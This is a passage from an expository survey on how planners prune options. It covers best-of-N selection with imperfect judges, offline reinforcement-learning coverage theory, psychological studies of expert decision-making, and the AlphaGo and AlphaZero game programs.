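Language models have the same problem when another model scores their answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed best-of-N with an imperfect judge. They assume that the judge is accurate on average over the answers the model typically produces. Let ε be the square root of the judge's average squared error on those answers, with quality scored from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect).

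A judge with a small average error can still be badly wrong about a rare answer. If ε is 0.01, the average squared error is 0.0001. A judge could have that average by scoring 9,999 out of 10,000 answers perfectly and giving a score of 1 to one answer worth 0. A planner that draws ten samples will almost never draw that worthless answer, but one that draws 10,000 will draw it about 63% of the time. Best-of-N will then select it over every answer worth less than 1.

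Huang and colleagues turn this into a limit on how far best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison source. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the shortfall is at most about

C/N + ε√N.

C is the average of g/m over good answers, with g and m as before, so it is larger when good answers are rarer in the model's output. C/N is the loss from failing to draw a good answer, and it falls as N grows. The loss from picking an overrated answer is ε√N, which rises with N. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the total is 1.03 for 10 samples, 0.20 for 100, 0.33 for 1,000 and 1.00 for 10,000. These figures are upper limits rather than predictions, and including the missing constants would change them. But Huang and colleagues also prove that for some problems the actual loss grows in proportion to √N.

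When the prior is weak, the judge therefore has to be very accurate. A planner looking for a one-in-a-million plan needs about three million samples. To keep ε√N below 0.1 with that many samples, ε would have to be below about 0.00006. A judge is unlikely to be that accurate unless it can check answers exactly, as a computer can check a formal proof.

Huang and colleagues propose a different selection rule, which accepts an answer with a probability that rises with its score up to a cap. An answer that the model rarely produces is therefore unlikely to be chosen, however high its score. With a well-chosen cap, the loss is at most about ε√C, and drawing more samples does not raise it above that limit. No rule that works only by sampling and scoring can do much better. In the worst case, every such rule loses at least a quarter of ε√C, which is 0.25 when C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01.

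Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per question from several small language models. When they tested one of these, Phi-3-Mini, on primary-school mathematics problems with the weakest of four judges, best-of-N gave accuracy 5.6% lower than taking one answer, while the capped rule left accuracy about the same. With the largest judge, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the capped rule by 12.4%. In this test, a better judge made much more difference than a more cautious rule. On many of the other tasks, the difference between the rules was within statistical error. The models were all small and from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current systems.

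### Judging an untried plan from old records

The error ε is an average over cases like those the judge has learned from, so it is a poor guide to the error on a plan that leads to other kinds of cases. Offline reinforcement learning deals with this problem. It is the study of how to choose actions from a fixed record of past actions and results, with no new trials. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) surveys the theory. In this field, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a fixed plan is a simple policy. The records come from some other policy, such as doctors' usual practice, and the planner has to estimate what would have happened under its own policy.

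One method, importance weighting, counts each recorded case more heavily the more it resembles what the new policy would have done. The weight is a product over all the steps in the case:

weight = product of (new policy's probability of the recorded action) / (old policy's probability of it).

Suppose doctors chose between treatments A and B by tossing a coin at each of 20 visits, and the new plan is to give A every time. The ratio at each visit is 1/0.5 = 2 if the patient received A, and 0 if the patient received B. A patient who received A at all 20 visits gets a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and everyone else gets zero. Only about one patient in a million has such a record, so a hospital with 10,000 patients would almost certainly have none. The estimate is correct on average, but making it reliable would take many millions of patients.

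This exponential growth, called the curse of horizon, is mild for plans that stay close to past practice. With a ratio of 1.05 at each step, the largest possible weight after 20 steps is about 2.7.

The planner can avoid the curse if its records describe each situation well enough that earlier events wouldn't help predict what happens next. It can then learn about each step separately and combine what it learns, even if nobody in the records followed the whole plan. For example, if the patients' condition never changed between visits, every visit at which a doctor gave A would be informative. The planner then needs data on each situation and action in the plan, a much weaker requirement than data on the complete sequence.

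The usual measure of this kind of data coverage is concentrability. It compares how often each combination of situation and action would occur under the new policy with how often it occurs in the data. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second. The error in the policy's estimated value is at most roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of this coefficient to the number of records. If a plan would spend 20% of its steps on a combination that makes up 0.1% of the data, the coefficient is at least 200. The planner may then need 200 times as many records as it would for a plan that matched the data exactly. If the plan includes a combination that never occurs in the data, the coefficient is infinite and there is no longer a guaranteed limit on the error.

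Tacit knowledge is a problem here because a notebook entry such as "culture looked wrong" does not fully describe the situation. Importance weighting does not require a full description, but it requires the probabilities with which people chose their actions, which are also unknown when the choice depended on something outside the record.

### Choosing among many plans, and the case for pessimism

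A planner that estimates the value of every policy and picks the one with the highest estimate needs good data on all of them, because a badly estimated policy can come out highest by chance, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Sometimes no dataset could be good enough. If each of 20 steps offers two actions, and each sequence of actions leads to a different outcome, there are 1,048,576 sequences. At least one of them must account for no more than a millionth of the records, however the records are distributed.

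Pessimism greatly reduces the requirement. A pessimistic planner estimates a range of plausible values for each option and chooses the one with the highest lower limit. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with three options, which the table shows with made-up numbers.

| Option | True value | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with a moderate amount of data | 80 | 78 | 68 to 88 |
| 2, with very little data | 30 | 90 | 20 to 160 |
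| 3, with plenty of data | 75 | 74 | 71 to 77 |

A planner that goes by the estimates picks option 2 and loses 50 points compared with the best choice. A pessimistic planner picks option 3, which has the highest lower limit, and loses 5. If the ranges are valid, the pessimistic planner's loss cannot exceed the gap between the best option's true value and its lower limit, which here is 80 − 68 = 12. This holds however little the planner knows about option 2, because the option it picks is worth at least its own lower limit, which is at least as high as the best option's lower limit.

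The same reasoning applies to policies with many steps. A pessimistic planner does about as well as any policy that the data cover properly, even if they don't cover the others, so it gets close to the best result when the data cover the best policy. If they cover only mediocre policies, the planner is guaranteed only a mediocre result, and it will usually choose a well-documented ordinary plan over an excellent unrecorded one.

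Pessimism suits a planner that cannot run trials. A planner that can run them easily often has reason to favour options with a high upper limit instead, because even a failed trial of option 2 would show that it is poor. Scientists choosing experiments are usually in between, since they can run some trials but not many.

Valid ranges, which a planner needs in order to be pessimistic about what it does not know, are also hard to get. A formula gives them for simple statistical models, but there is no equally reliable method for neural networks. Jiang and Xie report that practical systems use approximations that break the theoretical guarantees. One common approach penalises a policy for departing from the recorded actions, but the usual penalty grows only with the logarithm of the departure, which is too weak to rule out very large departures.

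### Why good coverage can still fall short

Offline planners usually estimate the value of a situation with a function fitted to the records. For ordinary prediction from examples, it is enough that the data cover the relevant cases and the candidate functions include the correct one. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that these two conditions are not enough for planning over several steps.

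One constructed family of problems has only two actions and two candidate value functions, one of which is always correct. The concentrability coefficient never exceeds 16. Even so, to be sure of finding a good policy, any method needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of S, the number of possible situations. If S is 10³⁰, that is on the order of 10¹⁰ records.

The difficulty arises because the records include situations that no policy could ever reach, and with so many possible situations the planner cannot reliably tell them from the reachable ones. Patterns in the irrelevant records then mislead it about how the reachable situations connect. Foster and colleagues also proved a version in which all the data come from policies that someone could follow. In that version, the number of records must grow either with the number of situations, or exponentially with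 the concentrability coefficient or the length of the plan.

A stronger assumption, called Bellman completeness, removes the problem. Many planners work backwards, setting the value of a situation equal to its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Bellman completeness requires that applying this step to any function in the candidate set produces another function in the set. Together with good data coverage, this is enough for reliable planning. But adding a single function to the set can break completeness, so a more flexible model is not automatically safer. Without completeness, some standard methods can fail to settle on any answer, even with unlimited data.

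### What the theorems leave open about models that generalise

These impossibility results are worst-case theorems. They show that every method fails on some problem, often one that theorists built for the proof. Real laboratories and hospitals have regularities that these problems lack, and a model that has learned those regularities could do much better than the worst case.

Concentrability also treats every unrecorded situation as completely unknown, however much it resembles recorded ones. Jiang and Xie describe less demanding measures that take similarity into account. Suppose an engineer has records from a furnace that ran half the time at 800 degrees and half at 1,000, and wants to predict the result at 900. No record is at 900 degrees, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite. But if the result changes linearly with temperature, the two recorded temperatures are enough to determine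 the line. The appropriate measure is then 1 + ((T − 900)/100)², where T is the new temperature. It equals 1 at 900 degrees, 2 at 1,000, 10 at 1,200 and 101 at 1,900. Predicting the result at 1,200 degrees therefore takes about ten times as many records as predicting it equally well at 900.

The saving depends entirely on the relationship being a straight line. If the material melts at 1,100 degrees, the prediction for 1,200 will be wrong, and no number of records from 800 and 1,000 degrees would reveal the error. An experienced engineer may know the melting point from other work, and a language model may have learned it from text about the material.

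How well a language model judges a new plan depends on which properties it uses to relate that plan to old ones. The model could judge an untried experiment well if thousands of published experiments share the properties that determine its outcome. If the outcome depends on something the published accounts leave out, the resemblance will be misleading and the score may be badly wrong. Chen and colleagues' coverage profile cannot distinguish these cases, because it uses only the probabilities a model gives to answers. Their directions for future work include a measure based on what the model has learned to represent.

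## Laboratory and field studies of how human experts discard options

Human experts also judge new cases by their resemblance to old ones. Psychologists studied this first in chess, where a player's strength is easy to measure, and later in simpler games and among firefighters. Their findings indicate which abilities planners gain from experience, and so which abilities a machine without that experience would need to get another way.

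### What chess masters see

Adriaan de Groot (1978), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, describes experiments he ran between 1938 and 1943. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a real tournament or match game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move, as if they were playing the game themselves. The strongest players were grandmasters, including two world champions. Masters chose better moves than weaker players, as de Groot had expected, but contrary to his expectations they did not calculate further ahead.

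*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that the masters de Groot studied considered about as many moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, but usually the right ones. Weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad moves. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations. Masters are therefore selective largely in which moves they think of in the first place.

To find out how masters do this, Chase and Simon repeated a memory test of de Groot's with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly on average, the amateur eight and the beginner four. In a second set of positions, none taken from the middle of an exchange, they placed 81%, 49% and 33% of the pieces correctly. When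 Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

The master's general memory was evidently no better than anyone else's. Chase and Simon explained the result with chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player stores as one item. If short-term memory holds about five items, a master who remembers more than 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five. The players' timing fitted this idea, since they put pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses of two seconds or more. Chase and Simon argued that good moves come to mind as a player rapidly recognizes chunks, before any calculation, and that years of practice had turned slow reasoning into fast perception. Computer simulations later supported an estimate of about 50,000 chunks for a master, though one critic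 thought this too high.

The experiment had only three players, and the master had not been playing much at the time. In later experiments, strong players usually kept a small advantage even on random boards. The test also measures memory for positions rather than choice of moves, so it supports the recognition account only indirectly. It does rule out the simpler explanation that masters just remember particular games. The master recognised four of the nine positions in the second set, but recalled those only slightly better than the rest (83% against 79%).

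### How far ahead experts look

De Groot's finding that masters look no deeper than weaker players has held up less well. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, gave players more complex positions and found that the stronger ones searched faster, deeper and more widely. Some of their figures for strong masters were ten times higher than those in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts can search extensively or evaluate a position rapidly, and choose according to the task.

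Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's method with 22 players, 11 of them grandmasters or international masters. These 11 searched faster than the other players, and both groups searched much faster than players in earlier studies. Even so, Connors and colleagues thought the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions. The studies are compatible if a master recognises the right move in an ordinary position but has to calculate in a difficult one. Very fast games, like those Kaplan played while adding numbers, would mostly show recognition.

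Chess is too complicated for psychologists to measure exactly how deep a player looks. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. They wrote a program to imitate human play. It scores a position quickly by counting patterns, such as three of a player's pieces in a line, then searches ahead along the most promising moves and prunes those with low scores. It also misses some patterns at random, to imitate lapses of attention. After the researchers fitted its settings to each of 40 participants, the program predicted 41% of their moves exactly, far more than chance. Observers who knew the game could hardly distinguish the program's play from a person's.

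In the main learning experiment, 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their average rating rose by 90 points on the Elo scale (the system used for chess), enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues used the fitted program to attribute 36 points of this gain to looking further ahead, by about one extra move over the five sessions, and 46 points to overlooking fewer patterns. The quality of the quick score did not improve, and its change lowered the players' rating by about 7 points. About 15 points of the gain remain unexplained.

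In another experiment, 30 players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. More time alone did not improve their play, although they looked further ahead. The fitted program suggests that they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of looking further ahead.

Data from 1,000 users of a mobile app, each with at least 100 games, confirmed that players look deeper and miss less as they gain experience. These users' quick scoring also improved, though it started out worse than the laboratory volunteers'. All the estimates of depth depend on the program's assumptions. The estimates are four to six moves ahead, which is more than people report, but the increase with experience appeared in several versions of the program.

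These results make recognition and search look less like competing explanations of expertise. In a further memory test, the better players were particularly good at reconstructing the patterns that the program uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that better recognition lets players evaluate each position faster and so examine more positions in the same time. Their players had at most a few months of practice at a game whose important patterns are easy to see. In chess, where many of the patterns are far from obvious, the researchers expect experts' knowledge of them to matter more.

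### Cutting off a plan at the first large loss

The four-in-a-row program was built on the assumption that people prune. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested directly when they do so. They trained 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. At each box, two keys led to different boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed sum. Most moves won or lost 20 pence, but some won 140 pence and others lost a large sum, which was 140 pence for one group, 100 for a second and 70 for a third. In each round, volunteers learned how many moves they had, from two to eight (eight moves allow 256 sequences), and tried to earn as much as possible.

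From one box, for example, a volunteer with three moves could lose 20 pence, gain 20 and lose 20, for a total of −20. Another route began with the large loss, followed by a loss of 20 and a gain of 140. Its total was −20 in the first group, +20 in the second and +50 in the third. Volunteers who refused to think past the large loss therefore gave up nothing in the first group, 40 pence in the second and 70 pence in the third.

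Huys and colleagues fitted a series of models to the volunteers' choices. The simplest model examines every sequence to the end. In the model that matters most here, thinking may stop after any move, and the person then counts everything beyond that point as zero. Let g be the probability of stopping after an ordinary move and s the probability of stopping after a large loss. A sequence with payoffs r₁, r₂ and r₃ then has the value

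r₁ + c₁r₂ + c₁c₂r₃,

where c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities of thinking on after the first and second moves. Each is 1 − s if the move incurred the large loss and 1 − g otherwise. Take a sequence that loses 20, loses 100 and wins 140, for a true total of +20. With made-up values of 0.2 for g and 0.5 for s, the model values it at −20 − 0.8 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 140 = −44. A profitable plan now looks like a bad one, because the person often never gets as far as the gain.

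The model that examines everything predicted 77% of choices. The best model predicted 91%, using separate values of g and s as well as a learned attraction to boxes that had usually led to rewards. The separate values were still justified after Huys and colleagues penalised models for extra complexity. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, s was higher than g. The value of s was also about the same in all three groups, so people were no less inclined to prune when pruning cost them money.

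People who dislike losses could behave in much the same way without pruning. If someone considers the whole sequence but feels the loss of 100 as a loss of 240, the total is −120, the same as if they had ignored the final gain. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models that let each person weigh every gain and loss differently. Adding separate stopping probabilities still improved the fit.

Volunteers in the 70-pence group did not always follow this habit. They would accept an early loss in a three-move problem to reach the large gain that followed, but they tended to avoid the same three moves at the end of a five-move problem. The best model reproduced this pattern with fixed values of g and s, so the pattern does not require people to decide deliberately when to prune.

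Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, again found strong pruning in 30 people with depression and 31 without. The two groups pruned equally, and pruning was unrelated to the severity of depression, although the first study had linked it to mild symptoms. This experiment used only the 140-pence loss, and an equally good route that avoided the loss was always available. It therefore confirms that people prune after large losses, but does not retest whether they still do so when pruning loses them money. The evidence for that comes from the 31 volunteers in the other two groups of the original experiment.

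The rule nearly halves the number of sequences to examine in a typical three-move problem, but it also discards plans like the chess sacrifices that worried Shannon. Researchers who abandon any project with a costly first year would make the same mistake. The volunteers had practised for little more than an hour, so the experiment shows a common human habit rather than an expert skill. Chess players do learn to look beyond a sacrifice, and experience may help people recognise which losses are worth looking beyond.

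### One option at a time

Experts often have to decide with lives at risk and no time to compare alternatives. The psychologist Gary Klein began studying such decisions in the 1980s. In Klein's first interview, a fire chief said that he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol, according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*.

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed fire commanders about difficult, non-routine incidents and examined 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. They found signs at fewer than 12% of these points that the commander had compared options side by side. At over 80%, the commander had recognised a familiar type of situation and gone straight to the action that usually suited it.

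From these interviews they developed the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, an experienced person first recognises the kind of situation they are in, which brings a likely action to mind. If there is time, they imagine carrying it out. A commander might picture a crew taking a hose up the main stairs and realise that the stairs could collapse before the crew got back down. The commander then adjusts the plan, perhaps by using a ladder, or drops it and considers the next one, and uses the first plan that seems to work. The model's central claim, according to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Gary Klein's website, is that experience can make a person's first option plausible.

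A hypothetical example shows how much the quality of initial ideas matters. If 80% of a commander's ideas are workable, and imagining them through exposes three-quarters of the unworkable ones without rejecting any good ones, the plan the commander finally accepts will be workable 94% of the time. A novice who checks ideas equally well, but has workable ones only 20% of the time, will accept a workable plan 50% of the time. Almost all of the commander's pruning happens before any option reaches conscious thought, as the Dreyfus brothers would have predicted.

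Interviews are imperfect evidence of this because people may forget the options they rejected, or may never have been aware of them, and a story told afterwards tends to make the chosen action look obvious. The percentages describe how commanders said they decided and don't measure how often they were right. Recognition is only one account of such decisions. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein et al., 1993) includes a review of nine models of how people decide in realistic settings. A planner with weeks to choose an experiment has more reason to compare several options than a commander at a fire.

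### When intuition deserves trust

Other psychologists had spent decades documenting how badly confident experts can judge. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe one tradition that is sceptical of expertise and another that is more favourable. They also describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making is real but develops only under certain conditions.

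One leading sceptic of expert intuition was the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. As a young man in the Israeli army, he had helped to assess candidates for officer training. The assessors felt sure of their predictions, but later results showed them to be almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

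An environment can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker involves a lot of luck, but the odds are stable and players can learn them. Firefighting and much of medicine are also fairly regular. Kahneman and Klein thought that the long-term prices of individual shares and distant political events were close to unpredictable, so nobody could develop real intuition about them, however long they practised. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide to skill, because people without skill can feel just as sure. Many professionals are skilled in only some parts of their work and may not notice where their skill ends.

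In one of their examples, nurses in intensive care units for newborns could sometimes tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and drew up a list of signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Much of the nurses' knowledge, like the short lead on the TEA laser, could be written down, but nobody had done so.

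### Simple formulas against experts

Much older research compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 of these comparisons, covering questions such as which students would succeed and which prisoners would reoffend. In nearly all of them, a formula that combined a few recorded facts did at least as well as the experts. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies of health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, while the experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16%.

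Formulas gain much of this advantage by being consistent, whereas an expert may judge the same case differently on different days. Suppose a formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes. Suppose also that an expert weighs the facts in the same way but adds random variation, so that the expert's judgements have a correlation of 0.8 with the formula's predictions. The expert's judgements then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, with the outcomes. The formula would correctly predict which of two cases will turn out better about 67% of the time, and the expert about 63%.

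For the same reason, a machine can outperform a single expert whose judgements it copies. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their answers to a personality test. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. The formulas' correlation with the diagnoses averaged 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians. The formulas had no information that the clinicians lacked, so this small gain came from leaving out the random variation in the clinicians' judgements.

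Meehl also recognized that experts can notice a rare and decisive fact that nobody thought to include in a formula. A formula might predict quite accurately whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. When experts are free to overrule a formula, however, they tend to find too many such exceptions and become less accurate overall.

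Most of these comparisons involve a single prediction about a familiar type of case with many recorded outcomes. People also had to choose which facts to put into the formula. A formula can judge options but cannot propose a treatment or an experiment, so the results are weak evidence of how well experts come up with options. Chess masters and fire commanders seem to owe most of their advantage to the options that occur to them.

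### Which planning tasks meet the conditions

The table gives rough ratings for six kinds of choice on Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. Its last column adds whether planners ever find out what a rejected option would have achieved, because a lack of such feedback is a particularly serious problem for pruning.

| Choice | How regular? | When is the result clear? | Can the planner learn about rejected options? |
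|---|---|---|---|
| A chess move | Very | Within hours | Yes, by analysing the game |
| The likely cause of a software bug | Very | Within minutes | Yes, by trying the next idea |
| A tactic at a fire | Fairly | Within minutes | Hardly ever |
| Whether a laboratory procedure will work | Fairly | Days or weeks | Sometimes |
| Which research problem to pursue | Weakly, and it changes | Years | Only if someone else pursues it |
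| Which share to buy for the long term | Hardly at all | Years | Yes, since prices are public |

An investor can look up how every rejected share performed, but share performance is too irregular for the investor to learn anything reliable from this. Scientists choosing experiments probably have some regularities to learn, but little feedback to learn them from. If a scientist runs ten of 100 possible experiments and six succeed, the scientist cannot tell whether this reflects good judgement, because nobody ran the other 90. If 60 of the 100 would have succeeded, a random choice would have done as well on average.

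Research results also come slowly. It takes roughly 190 outcomes to have a good chance of distinguishing someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing between two equally likely answers. A programmer who tests ten ideas a day gets that many in four weeks, but a scientist who finishes four experiments a year would need nearly 50 years. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because scientists often learn why an experiment failed and also learn from their colleagues' results. But it suggests that a long career provides much less practice in choosing projects than in carrying them out.

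Research judgement is therefore probably more reliable on some tasks than on others, as Kahneman and Klein described for other kinds of expertise. An experienced biologist has seen hundreds of cell cultures die and should be good at spotting a procedure that will kill them. The same biologist may have chosen only five or six major research problems, and has much less basis for confidence about which new one will matter in ten years. A machine that lacks an expert's experience should be at its greatest disadvantage when judging procedures, especially if the relevant signs are never written down. The human advantage in choosing research problems may be small.

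Comparisons between machines and experts need to separate the two. They also need to include a simple formula, because a machine could match the experts just by applying a few recorded facts consistently. Such a machine would be a useful judge, but its performance would not show that it had acquired the experts' tacit knowledge.

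## Board games: machines that learn to prune with and without human examples

Researchers can train one game-playing network on records of human play and another only on its own games, then let the two compete. No such experiment can show how a chess grandmaster would have played without ever seeing another person's games.

Go is a particularly good example of tacit knowledge because human players clearly had good judgement, but nobody could write it down in a form that a computer could use. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, no scientist found rules of thumb that worked well in Go, so programs had to learn from games instead.

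### How networks and search divide the work

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind. It has two main networks. The policy network gives every legal move a prior probability, so the program can concentrate on a few likely moves. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program can look a few moves ahead instead of playing on to the end.

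Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the program has not yet examined. The program scores that position and uses the score to update the running average of every move that led there. After a fixed number of simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

A rule called PUCT determines which move each simulation follows. In the version that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used for AlphaGo's successor, the program picks the move a with the highest value of

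Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the move's average score so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is its prior, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total number of simulations from this position. The constant c sets how much the prior counts. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that have a high prior but have been tried in few simulations.

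Suppose c is 1, the program has run 100 simulations, and there are three legal moves.

| Move | Prior | Times tried | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.34 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The program tries B in the next simulation, even though A has the better average, because it has tried B much less often. If the average scores of A and B don't change, the program first tries C after about 240 simulations. If C's prior were 0.001, the program would first try it after about 11,000.

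PUCT therefore never permanently rules out a move, but a move with a low enough prior goes untried when time is limited. AlphaGo's successor ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, too few to reach a move like C with a prior of 0.001. A program that learns from its own searches might then never discover that such a move was good. To prevent this, its designers mixed random noise into the priors for the current position during training, with a weight of 25%, so that any move had some chance of being tried.

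### Learning from people, then without them

AlphaGo's policy network first learned from 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server. On new positions, it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network through self-play (games against versions of itself). The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

In October 2015 the full program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

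The original policy network guided the search better than the improved copy did, although it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had trained the copy to find the single best one. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the theory of coverage, since a player that puts nearly all its probability on one move will sometimes leave out the right one. The judge, a value network, worked better when trained on the improved copy's games than on the original's.

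AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with random moves and played against itself, searching before each move. The search usually chose better moves than its neural network alone would have. DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, then used the improved network to guide the next round of searches. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

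A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, playing 29 million games, and then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same type of network and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games and it used some hand-designed features.

To compare copying with practice more directly, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, but only on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, and at first it also played better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. A model can therefore agree with experts more often and still make worse decisions.

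These experiments show that a program can reach superhuman strength in Go without human examples, but not that human examples do harm. The network trained on human games had no self-play, and Master differed from AlphaGo Zero in other ways besides starting from human games. A clean test would train two otherwise identical programs with the same amount of self-play, starting only one from human games.

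During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard sequences of corner moves that professionals use, then came to prefer some variations that nobody had known. But it was slow to master ladders, long chases across the board that human beginners learn early.

### Fewer positions, chosen better

DeepMind then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero. It learned chess without human examples by playing 44 million games against itself in about nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero played roughly 240 times as many.

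In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then a leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

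Stockfish also had to prune, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the work, lists its methods. Besides alpha–beta pruning, which is safe, Stockfish used many rules of thumb devised by people. One relies on the assumption that making a move is nearly always better than passing. If a player would still be far ahead after missing a turn, the program can usually stop examining that line. Stockfish's judgement therefore came from knowledge that chess experts and programmers could state, whereas AlphaZero learned its judgement, which let it search much more selectively.

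Counting positions exaggerates AlphaZero's efficiency, however, because its network uses far more computation to score each one. The programs also ran on different hardware, so nobody could give them exactly equal computing resources.

These results are now eight to ten years old, and the two approaches have since moved closer together. Stockfish still uses alpha–beta search but now scores positions with a small, fast neural network. Its main rival is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 rating list that gives Stockfish 3,652 points and Leela 3,444. But *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leela has won several computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish since adopting the paper's new network design. In chess, fast evaluation with a very large search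 and slower, better evaluation with a smaller search can evidently reach similar strength.

### How much judgement fits into a network

Switching off a program's search shows how well it can choose a move without looking ahead. The table compares Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 75%.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
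|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not given | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| A self-play chess program from 2026 | 1,658 | not given | 3,251 |

The AlphaZero and Leela figures come from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), which allowed both programs 400 simulations a move. The last row comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which allowed 100,000 searches a move. Only AlphaZero and Leela share a scale, so the other rows are useful mainly for comparing a program with itself. Search helped every program a great deal, with diminishing returns. In the 2026 program, the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

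Ruoss and colleagues also tried to put as much as possible of the judgement a chess engine gets from search into a network that does no search. They took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each position, spending a twentieth of a second per move. The resulting 15.3 billion scores would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. The largest network learned to predict these scores, and it plays the move with the highest predicted score.

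This network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, although only 1.3% of their starting positions were in its training data. Most of its skill must therefore come from applying what it learned to new positions.

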